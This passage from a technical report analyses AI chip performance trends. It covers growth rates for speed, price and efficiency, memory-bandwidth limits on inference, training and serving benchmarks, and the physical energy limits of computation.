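The ten-year column comes from compounding. A doubling time of 1.43 years gives seven doublings in a decade, or a factor of 128. The memory doubling times average about 3.35 years, which gives three doublings, or a factor of eight. If both trends run for ten years, a chip will be able to do 16 times as much arithmetic for each byte it fetches, and a growing share of jobs will be limited by memory speed.

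In these fits, time accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of 16-bit speed, but only 54% for price and 16% for power. A card in a standard server slot is usually limited to about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs draw between 200 and 300. The 15-year doubling time for power therefore mostly reflects Nvidia's ordinary cards. Power has recently grown faster than even the 8.45-year doubling time for the fastest GPUs implies. It doubled about every three years between the V100, at 300 watts, and Rubin, at a reported 2,300.

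The sample also contains several versions of the same chip. These are not independent observations, so the study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Over a decade, that is a factor of about 20, compared with a factor of 130 in the study by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Both studies use the peak 16-bit speeds in manufacturers' specifications.

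One difference between the studies is which chips they include. Epoch AI collects data on more than 180 accelerators from all makers, including any GPU or TPU used to train a notable model and others clearly meant for machine learning. Its entries for 2017 include the V100, with 16 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and the Quadro P600, a workstation card with 1.2 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives a lot of weight to chips rarely used for AI. Their own sample has a milder form of the same problem, because neither study weights chips by sales. A rare variant of the A100, for example, counts as much as the A100 itself.

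The treatment of tensor cores probably matters more. Epoch AI puts their speeds in a separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core speed as soon as a GPU has one. The P100 of 2016, the last flagship without tensor cores, did 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 does about 130 trillion on its general-purpose units and 989 trillion on its tensor cores. From the P100 to the H100, general-purpose speed rose by 33% a year and the best available speed by 82%. From the V100, which already had tensor cores, to the H100, the rates were 31% and 48%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the introduction of tensor cores in 2017.

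Epoch AI's data do not fully separate general-purpose speeds from tensor-core speeds. The general-purpose series lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion operations per second, the same figure as in the tensor-core series and 17 times the H100's general-purpose speed. If the fit included entries like this one, the 36% estimate is too high for general-purpose units.

Del Sozzo and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that the two kinds of unit compete for the same area of silicon, so a designer can trade some of one for more of the other. Pooling is the right choice for measuring how much faster neural networks could run. It is riskier for prediction, because tensor cores were introduced only once, and a growth rate that includes their introduction will be too high for a period with no comparable invention.

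A second Epoch AI figure supports this reading of the disagreement. In its overview of AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that "raw machine learning performance" per chip has grown by about 1.6× a year since 2015. That is a doubling every 1.47 years, almost the same as the 1.43 years in the Nvidia study. "Raw machine learning performance" presumably means each chip's best speed on neural networks, including tensor cores. Measured that way, 16-bit speed rose by 66% a year from the P100 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025.

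Comparing chips in a fixed number format still requires some judgement. GPUs had no special 16-bit hardware before 2016 and ran 16-bit work at their 32-bit speed, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use that speed for older chips. They also count TF32, a tensor-core format, as 32-bit, although it stores only 19 bits. Including TF32 helps explain why their 32-bit rate is 51% a year while the Epoch AI figure they compare it with is 28%.

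Estimates of energy efficiency growth show a similar spread. Epoch AI reports that leading chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year, but the doubling time it gives, about 2.7 years, implies only 29%. In its own example, the B200 of 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is growth of 32% a year and closer to the lower figure. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 55% a year at 16 bits, over a longer period that includes the introduction of tensor cores. From the V100 to Rubin, the rate is only 17% a year, if Rubin's reported power is correct.

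### Huang's law

The highest published rate is named after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He originally claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. In 2024 Nvidia presented a stronger version, a thousandfold gain in eight years, from the P100's 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to the B200's 20,000 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this equals 138% growth a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Ten years at that rate would make chips about 5,800 times as fast.

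The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. At a dense 16 bits the B200 reaches 2,500 trillion, so the thousandfold gain splits into

132 (16-bit speed) × 4 (from 16 bits to 4) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 1,050

The first factor alone, growth in dense 16-bit speed, is 84% a year. This is well above the 69% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for the fastest GPUs, mainly because the comparison starts just before tensor cores arrived. Starting a year later, with the V100, reduces the growth to 53% a year.

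Huang's law thus fairly describes Nvidia's headline figures over those eight years, but it fits the general trend badly. In a study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.31 years, less than half as fast as Huang originally claimed.

### Speed per dollar

Price-performance grows more slowly than speed because newer chips cost more. Before Epoch AI's 2022 study of those 470 GPUs, published estimates of the doubling time for GPU price-performance ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Epoch AI found errors in the data behind the 1.5-year estimate, which the researchers who made it then corrected. Epoch AI's own estimate was 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

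In the same study, the doubling time depended on which chips were counted. It was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs in the sample that researchers had used in machine learning, and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had partly moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew, which would make the machine-learning trend look faster than the hardware's real progress. It therefore preferred the figure for the whole sample.

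| Chips compared | Performance measured | Price used | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | Release price | 33% | 2.46 |
| Successive AI chips since the early 2010s | Computation per dollar | Release price | 32% | about 2.5 |
| 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Dense 16-bit speed | Launch price | 41% | 2.0 |
| AI chips sold each quarter since 2023 | Speed × bits per number | Spending on chips | 49% | 1.7 |

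The first three rows use each model's launch price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts a series of this type from Epoch AI's data, with 32-bit speed and prices in 2024 dollars. Our World in Data notes that such a series leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, as well as the faster low-precision formats that AI training typically uses.

Launch prices are also hard to find. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its top data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out about a third of their GPUs because they couldn't find reliable prices. They also didn't adjust for inflation, so their growth rate would be a few percentage points higher in constant dollars.

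Number formats also affect price comparisons. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 but does 17 times as much computation per dollar, which implies that it is about 100 times as fast. At 16 bits it is only 47 times as fast, so the comparison seems to measure the H100 in a shorter format than the P100. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain per dollar is about eightfold.

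The last row of the table answers a different question, namely how much performance the average dollar bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them. A chip that sells in the millions therefore counts for far more than one that few people buy. Performance here is speed multiplied by the number of bits, a measure that comes from US export controls. An H100 scores 989 × 16 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 at 8 bits, which are the same, so a shorter format normally earns a chip no extra credit. (It can on chips such as the B300 and Rubin, whose 4-bit units are disproportionately fast.)

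A series like this can rise even when no chip has improved. Suppose an old chip provides one unit of performance per dollar and a new one provides two. If buyers spend 10% of their money on the new chip, the average is 1.1 units per dollar, and if they spend 80%, it is 1.8. Something similar happened with Blackwell. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 in constant 2025 dollars, but it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Blackwell.

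So the faster growth since 2023 may not mean that hardware progress has sped up. An annual rate based on one flat stretch and one jump is unreliable because it depends heavily on when the series starts and ends. The release-price figure of about 2.5 years is a safer measure of long-run progress in chip designs, since it covers many generations. The spending-weighted series better shows what the industry got for its money in a particular year. Neither measures the price of a finished task, which has fallen much faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

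### How an earlier forecast turned out

In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast how fast GPUs could become before transistors stopped shrinking. The model used data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The number of cores and the size of the transistors accounted for 95% of the variation in the GPUs' speed (again in logarithms). The researchers extended the trend in each until it reached a limit. Transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, slightly wider than a silicon atom. After that, designers could still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores became too small to work well.

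Neither limit is known exactly, so the researchers ran the projection 1,000 times with different values. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and the gains from extra cores end in about 2033. Top GPUs would double in speed every 2.69 years until they level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores.

The predicted pace has been roughly right so far. The fastest chip of 2021 in Epoch AI's data is AMD's MI250X, with 4.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Doubling that every 2.69 years gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ by August 2025. AMD's MI300X had passed this by December 2023, with 1.6 × 10¹⁴, but Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, reached only 0.8 × 10¹⁴. The MI300X is already within the model's range for the final ceiling. It is too early to tell whether performance will plateau, because the forecast window begins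 in 2027.

But the forecast was for general-purpose 32-bit speed, which had stopped mattering much to AI. In the three years from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia raised that speed by only a fifth, while it multiplied 16-bit tensor-core speed by two and a half. Someone who used the forecast to predict the speed of neural networks would have been badly wrong, even though the model predicted 32-bit speed reasonably well.

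The same thing may now be happening at 16 bits. The data of Del Sozzo and colleagues end in 2025, so Rubin is a first test of their trend. The B200 reached 2,500 trillion operations per second in 2024, and growth of 69% a year would bring that to about 7,100 trillion by 2026. Rubin reaches 4,000 trillion, which is growth of 26% a year. From the B200 to Rubin, dense 4-bit speed grew by 87% a year. One slow generation doesn't refute the trend, because the step from the V100 to the A100 was also slow (36% a year) and the H100 then caught up. Still, a 16-bit series will miss most of what Nvidia gains from its shift to 4-bit arithmetic.

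A forecast of price-performance has held up better. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025. That matches Epoch AI's current estimate from release prices, though the spending-weighted series has grown faster.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth rates they found will continue, because many of the gains came from steps that chipmakers cannot repeat for long, such as using fewer bits per number and putting two dies in one package. Epoch AI also sees little or no room for going below 4 bits.

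## What the chips deliver in use: benchmarks and the memory limit

The growth rates in the last section all describe peak speed, which a chip reaches only when every arithmetic unit has work on every clock cycle. Keeping the units supplied with data is hard. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its memory delivers only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers. A program therefore has to perform about 590 operations on each number it fetches to keep all the units busy.

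### The roofline rule

In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson, computer scientists at Berkeley, turned this into a simple rule, the roofline model:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does per byte it fetches from memory. A program's maximum speed rises in proportion to its intensity until it reaches the chip's peak speed, and then stays constant. It reaches the peak at an intensity equal to peak speed divided by memory bandwidth, which is 295 FLOP per byte for the H100 at 16 bits. Memory bandwidth limits programs below that intensity, so doubling the chip's arithmetic units would not speed them up, while programs above it are limited by arithmetic and would gain nothing from faster memory.

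Multiplying two square matrices of width 8,192 at 16 bits takes about 2,700 operations per byte moved to or from memory, so an H100 can in principle do it at full speed. Multiplying a single list of 8,192 numbers by such a matrix takes only one operation per byte, so memory bandwidth limits the chip to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one per cent of its peak.

The rule gives an upper limit on performance because it assumes that fetching data and doing arithmetic overlap perfectly, and in this basic form it ignores the links between chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* therefore treats a roofline as a theoretical assessment and recommends timing the real model as well.

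### Generating text on one chip

A language model handles a request in two phases (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026). The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once by multiplying one matrix by another, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The second, decode, generates the answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all the active weights.

If one Rubin chip runs a model with 50 billion active parameters, stored in 8 bits each, it must read 50 GB of weights for every new token. Its memory delivers 19.2 TB/s, so a single user gets at most 384 tokens per second. Each token takes 100 billion operations, so at that speed the chip performs 38 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.22% of its dense FP8 peak of about 17,500 trillion. At the 22 TB/s that Nvidia first announced, the limit would have been 440 tokens per second, or 0.25% of the peak. The later cut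 in bandwidth lowered a single user's maximum speed by about an eighth without changing any FLOP/s figure on the specification sheet.

Operators get around this by serving many users together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for the next token of every request in the batch, so a step for a hundred requests takes hardly longer than a step for one. Arithmetic and memory reads take equal time at about 456 requests (400 at the original bandwidth), when the chip would produce 175,000 tokens per second in total. Larger batches slow down everyone's answer.

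A single user can also get more than 384 tokens per second if several chips share the model and each reads only its part of the weights. Another method is speculative decoding, where a process that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them in one pass.

The size of the balancing batch is a handy measure of the memory wall, engineers' name for the tendency of arithmetic speed to grow faster than memory bandwidth. The table lists this size for each chip, calculated from Nvidia's specifications for the shortest number format that the chip's tensor cores run fast enough to be useful for language models.

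| Chip | Format | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Requests needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 312 | 1.6 | 195 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 8 | 313 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 19.2 | 456 |

The batch has grown 3.3-fold in nine years, but only from 139 to 208 at a constant 16 bits. This is much slower growth than the fitted trends suggest. Those of Del Sozzo and colleagues imply that the ratio of compute to bandwidth grows sixteenfold per decade, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* also has compute doubling nearly twice as fast as bandwidth. One reason for the difference is that the table starts with the V100, so it leaves out the sixfold increase in 16-bit speed that tensor cores had just brought. Another is that shorter numbers, such as 4-bit weights, are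 quicker to fetch as well as quicker to multiply.

### Long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

The calculation so far counts only the weights. Attention also needs information about every earlier token. To avoid recomputing it, the model stores two lists of numbers, the keys and values, for each token at each layer. This store is called the KV cache. Llama 3-70B has 80 layers and keeps 2 × 1,024 numbers per token in each, or about 0.16 MB per token at 8 bits. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 16 GB.

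Each request has its own store, so a batch cannot share one read of it as it does with the weights. Suppose the 50-billion-parameter model stores as much per token as Llama does. Rubin's 288 GB of memory then has room for the weights and 14 contexts of 100,000 tokens, and each step must read about 280 GB. The chip can run 69 steps a second, or 960 tokens per second across all 14 users, compared with 175,000 for the ideal batch without stored context. It still uses only about 2% of its arithmetic capacity.

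Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the calculation. A model that stores 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token is quick for one user, because the chip reads only those 40 billion. But different tokens use different blocks of weights, so a large batch requires reading nearly all 600 billion. On average, each weight is used for only one token in 15. To use each weight 456 times per step, the system has to process about 6,800 requests at once.

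That number is much of the reason for building rack-sized machines. If 72 GPUs share one copy of the model, about 6,800 requests come to 95 per GPU. A server with eight GPUs needs the same number of requests, or 855 per GPU, and doesn't have enough memory to hold their contexts.

Designers are addressing the cache problem in several ways. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Amazon claims that a new compression method made the cache 3.5 times smaller in internal tests without loss of quality. Amazon has also split the two phases between two chips, with prefill on an ordinary Trainium3 and decode on a chip that has its memory on the same silicon. Amazon says this raises the output of its Ergo model from just over 400 tokens per second to as many as 2,200. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts more such specialisation, because the ratio of arithmetic to memory that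 a job needs varies widely with the application and the model's design.

Cheaper storage can help too. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions for eight hours on a server with eight B300s. When contexts had to stay in the GPUs' own memory, 60% of the prefill work was repetition, because the server had discarded contexts it later needed. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA, which sells the flash system, designed the test, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

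### Training: MLPerf, utilisation and goodput

The memory limit affects training much less, because each step processes millions of tokens and uses every weight for all or many of them. Communication between chips, uneven workloads and breakdowns slow training instead, and the training runs described earlier reached only 21% to 56% of peak speed.

Google reported goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, meaning that the chips spent 93% of the run's time computing rather than waiting for repairs and restarts. Goodput differs from utilisation, which also depends on how fast the chips compute. If the chips average 40% of peak while they are working, a run with 93% goodput delivers 37% of peak overall.

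The standard public test of training speed is MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Entrants train a specified model to a specified quality, and the score is the time they take. In version 6.0, from June 2026, Nvidia reported 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 8,192 GPUs. (Nvidia lists these as GB300s on one page and GB200s on another. Both are Blackwell GPUs paired with Nvidia's own CPUs, in racks of 72 GPUs.) That is 276 GPU-hours, whereas DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours, on slower chips, to train the original. The test therefore covers a tiny fraction of a real run, and a system that does well on it may still break down often during two months of training.

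Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 racks at equal scale. By its specifications, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at dense 4-bit arithmetic and no faster at 8 or 16 bits. The best measured gain is therefore about the same as the specified gain for training that can use 4-bit arithmetic.

In the next round, in November, Google reported that 8,192 Ironwood chips finished a pre-training test in 1.70 minutes, and that scaling was 96% efficient up to 4,096 chips. Scaling efficiency compares a large cluster with a small one of the same chips, so it too can be high while utilisation is mediocre. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the largest entries as 10,240 GB300s and 1,024 Rubins for Nvidia, 8,192 chips for Google and 128 for AMD. Entrants choose their cluster sizes and can skip tests. Hardwareluxx found only one test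 that allowed a clean three-way comparison of accelerators at the same scale.

On unchanged hardware, better software made AMD's entries about 20% faster and Nvidia's between 20% and 85% faster. The 85% gain is larger than the gain from GB200 to GB300. An MLPerf score therefore depends on engineers' tuning as well as the chip, which favours companies that can assign many engineers to the work.

### Serving: one machine, many speeds

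Inference speed depends on batch size, the number of requests processed together. Larger batches raise total output but slow down each user's response. Patel and colleagues compare large batches to a bus and small ones to a racing car. MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November 2026, publishes results at many batch sizes. According to Nexithon Technologies' account of the results for Rubin's 72-GPU platform, five simultaneous requests got 161 tokens per second each, or 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, but each user got only 32 tokens per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

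MLPerf's older "offline" inference test supplies all requests at the start and doesn't count waiting times, so it favours the largest possible batches. AMD says its MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on this test with DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Rubin. PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* points out that AMD compared its own laboratory measurement from October with an earlier official entry.

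The claim implies about 16,400 tokens per second for Rubin. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating those tokens takes 1.2 quadrillion operations per second, or 3.5% of Rubin's dense 4-bit peak. Reading the prompts adds to that, but most of Rubin's arithmetic capacity still goes unused, even under these favourable conditions.

InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures total output across the full range of speeds per user. It runs open models on nearly 1,000 GPUs and repeats the tests as the software changes. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that a GPU in a GB300 rack produced up to 65 times as many tokens as an H100 when both ran at 8 bits, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300 ran at 4 bits. By specification, the GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth.

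Part of the excess is a real gain from the rack. At 60 tokens per second per user, a GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server, although the two GPUs use essentially the same silicon. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage nearly disappeared, and the rack cost more per token. Batches at that speed are so small that the work fits in one server.

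The other part depends on which point on the curve is compared. Suppose an old machine can serve 20 users at 40 tokens per second each but only one user at 75, while a new machine can serve 150 users at 40 and 55 users at 75. The new machine serves 7.5 times as many users at the lower speed and 55 times as many at the higher one. Just above the old machine's top speed, the ratio is infinite because the old machine can't serve anyone. An "up to" figure usually comes from near that top speed, so it is accurate for a customer who needs that speed but useless as an average.

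Software also affects these results. AMD nearly doubled its chips' output on the 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 test in less than two months, while the H200's results on one established setup did not change in four months. Nvidia and AMD both supply hardware or engineers to help with the tuning. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that entrants to other benchmarks often submit software built specifically for the test, which SemiAnalysis tries to avoid by using publicly available versions.

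### Tests with coding agents

The original InferenceX tests used separate requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Coding agents work in many turns, and each turn resends almost everything from the turn before. In August 2026, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra introduced *AgentX*, an addition to InferenceX that replays real coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens. In these sessions, more than 95% of the model's input is already in the cache.

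This favours machines with a lot of memory and fast links. At 70 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million tokens cost $0.04 on B300 servers and $0.01 on GB300 racks, although both again use the same GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. Developers have also begun to tune for the test. Quilici and colleagues count over 70 changes to public serving software that targeted AgentX. They argue that most of these changes also speed up real traffic, which is plausible for coding agents but less so for uses like short chats.

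In SemiAnalysis' tests, Google's Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on single requests at 8 bits (*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, 2026). Its specifications are slightly below theirs, so the advantage must come largely from price. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, November 2026) added AgentX results for four models. On one of them, GLM-5.2, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X at 8 bits. Nvidia's chips were cheaper per token than Ironwood when they ran the model at 4 bits, but the answers were less accurate. Which company's chips are the better value for that model therefore depends on how much accuracy the buyer will give up. Nvidia has a team working on its benchmark entries, so the ranking may change.

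AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the test replays sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the system misses its targets. At the easiest level for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three quarters of requests must run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95% must get their first token within ten seconds. The sessions are secret, which makes it harder to tune systems for them.

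Nvidia published numbers from the first results. One GB300 served 57.5 agents and one H200 served 1.4, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt the figures were 61,400 and 2,600, a ratio of 24, because the GB300 drew about 940 watts and the H200 about 540. Three details weaken the comparison:

- Nvidia tuned the GB300 itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that it may have more room to improve.
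- The power figure covers the GPUs and their memory but leaves out networking, CPUs and cooling, and a rack that ties 72 GPUs together needs a good deal of networking.
- Nvidia gives the speed levels as 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second, where Artificial Analysis gives 20, 60 and 180.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

If agents per GPU can differ by a factor of 41 between chips whose peak speeds differ by 2.5, then H100-equivalents are a poor unit for counting how many agents the world's chips can run. In November 2026 Epoch AI proposed another. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents the Inference Performance Index, which rates each chip in GB300-equivalents:

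index = requests the chip can serve at once ÷ requests a GB300 can serve at once

Both numbers come from a model of the hardware, not from timed runs. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request in the model has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate accounts for arithmetic speed, low-precision support, memory size and bandwidth, and the speed of the links between chips.

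The H100 and the H200 have identical arithmetic speed, so they tie in any ranking by FLOP/s. The index, however, rates one H200 as equal to roughly three H100s, since it puts a GB300 at about 25 H100s but only 8 H200s. The H200 rates higher because it has 141 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100, which leaves more room for contexts. In a rough calculation, a model that takes up 600 GB of the 640 GB on eight H100s leaves 5 GB per GPU for contexts. The same model leaves 66 GB per GPU on eight H200s and about 280 GB per GPU on a rack of 72 GB300s. The index also rates a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack at 1.9 times a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although the two chips share the same silicon.

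The table collects the ratios for the GB300 against the two older chips.

| Measure | Compared with | GB300's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Peak dense 8-bit speed | H100 or H200 | 2.5× |
| Memory bandwidth | H100 | 2.4× |
| Inference Performance Index | H200 | 8× |
| Inference Performance Index | H100 | 25× |
| AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | H200 | 24× |
| AgentPerf, agents per GPU | H200 | 41× |
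| InferenceX, both at 8 bits | H100 | up to 65× |

AgentPerf, InferenceX and the index all show a gain well above what the specifications imply, though the index's figures are lower than the other two for both older chips. The index doesn't account for the maturity of the software or the quirks of particular models. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300's real throughput was about half of what the index's model predicted. Chips with less mature software probably fall short by more, so these errors would not cancel out of the ratios between chips. The ratings also depend on the workload. With 262,000 tokens of stored context per request, memory is bound to dominate, and a workload of short questions would bring the ratings closer to FLOP/s.

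By contrast, the index rates the next generation, Rubin, as equal to about 2.2 GB300s, well below its 3.5-fold gain in dense 8-bit speed. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and memory size stayed at 288 GB, so we would expect about that result if memory were the limit.

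## What physics and supply allow: the limits on further growth

The world's AI computing capacity grows because each chip improves and because factories make more chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that total capacity grows 3.4× a year. Epoch AI also estimates that performance per chip grows about 1.6× a year, so the number of chips must grow about 2.1× a year. If chip designs stopped improving, capacity could still double every year for as long as suppliers sustained that growth. Physics and design limit the performance of each chip, and factories, electricity and money limit the number of chips.

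### The least energy an operation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting a bit to 0, whatever its value, reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the circuit's entropy by *k* ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases information all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different input pairs, so the input can't be recovered from that output.

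A circuit that never discards information is not subject to this bound. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), such reversible computations have no known minimum energy in classical physics. The paper also reports that a 2012 processor used one idea from the field, a clock circuit that recycles part of its energy, to cut its total energy consumption by 24%. A fully reversible chip would need a very different design from today's chips.

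*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how close chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology behind practically all current processors, can get to Landauer's bound. These chips must stay well above the bound for several reasons, the first of which is reliability. A transistor stores a bit behind an energy barrier *E*, and random thermal motion gets past the barrier with a probability of roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). A barrier of *kT* ln 2 would therefore fail half the time. If each of an H100's 80 billion transistors had one chance to fail per clock tick, the chip would produce about 600 errors a second with barriers of 40 *kT*, and one every nine days with barriers of 60 *kT*.

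One operation also takes many switches. A minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, and real chips add control circuits. Each switch must then charge a wire to pass on its result. The energy per operation is

*E* = *N* × (*Q* + *cLV*²)

where *N* is the number of switches, *Q* the energy of one switch, *c* the wire's capacitance per unit of length, *L* its length and *V* the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range of values that future chips might reach.

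| Quantity | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | Bare multiplier, or multiplier with control circuits |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 2 today, almost unchanged from 2007 to 2022 |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Leakage and errors at lower voltages |

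An H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that length at 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, so wires limit energy efficiency more than erasure does.

Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges and reached a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, they divided it by 16, because a multiplier's work grows with the square of the number of bits. The result was 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation (0.7 orders of magnitude). If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years. At Rubin's reported 2,300 watts, its dense 4-bit peak is 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, so the central estimate is still about 310 times higher.

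That estimate is for digital, irreversible chips near room temperature and excludes optical and analogue designs. It also understates the energy needed to access memory, because it uses the wire lengths inside an arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading ordinary memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit today. At that rate, fetching one 4-bit number would use as much energy as 94,000 operations at their limit for arithmetic. Few programs perform that many operations on each number they fetch, so the energy used to move data would constrain a real system long before its arithmetic reached the limit.

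A limit on energy efficiency eventually limits how far the price of computation can fall. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price of $30,000. The arithmetic of training Llama 3-70B takes about 1.25 million kilowatt-hours at the H100's peak efficiency, or $125,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the estimated efficiency limit, the electricity would cost about $600, which would be the minimum cost of that arithmetic even if the chips were free.

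### Nearer limits: area, heat and precision

Long before designers reach these limits, they face slower gains in everything they have relied on so far. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Even if the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, the same area would hold just 1.6 times as many transistors.

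On-chip memory has improved more slowly than logic. A TPU v2 had 32 MB of fast on-chip working memory, and Ironwood has 128 MB, but Ironwood's 16-bit speed is 50 times as high. Ironwood therefore has about a twelfth as much working memory per unit of speed, so it must reuse data more efficiently or fetch it from HBM more often. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the slower improvement to the density of SRAM, the type of memory used for this purpose, which grew more slowly than that of logic.

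Larger dies can't make up the difference, because the H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, already fills 95% of the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Putting two dies in a package doubles the speed, but it also uses twice the silicon and roughly twice the power.

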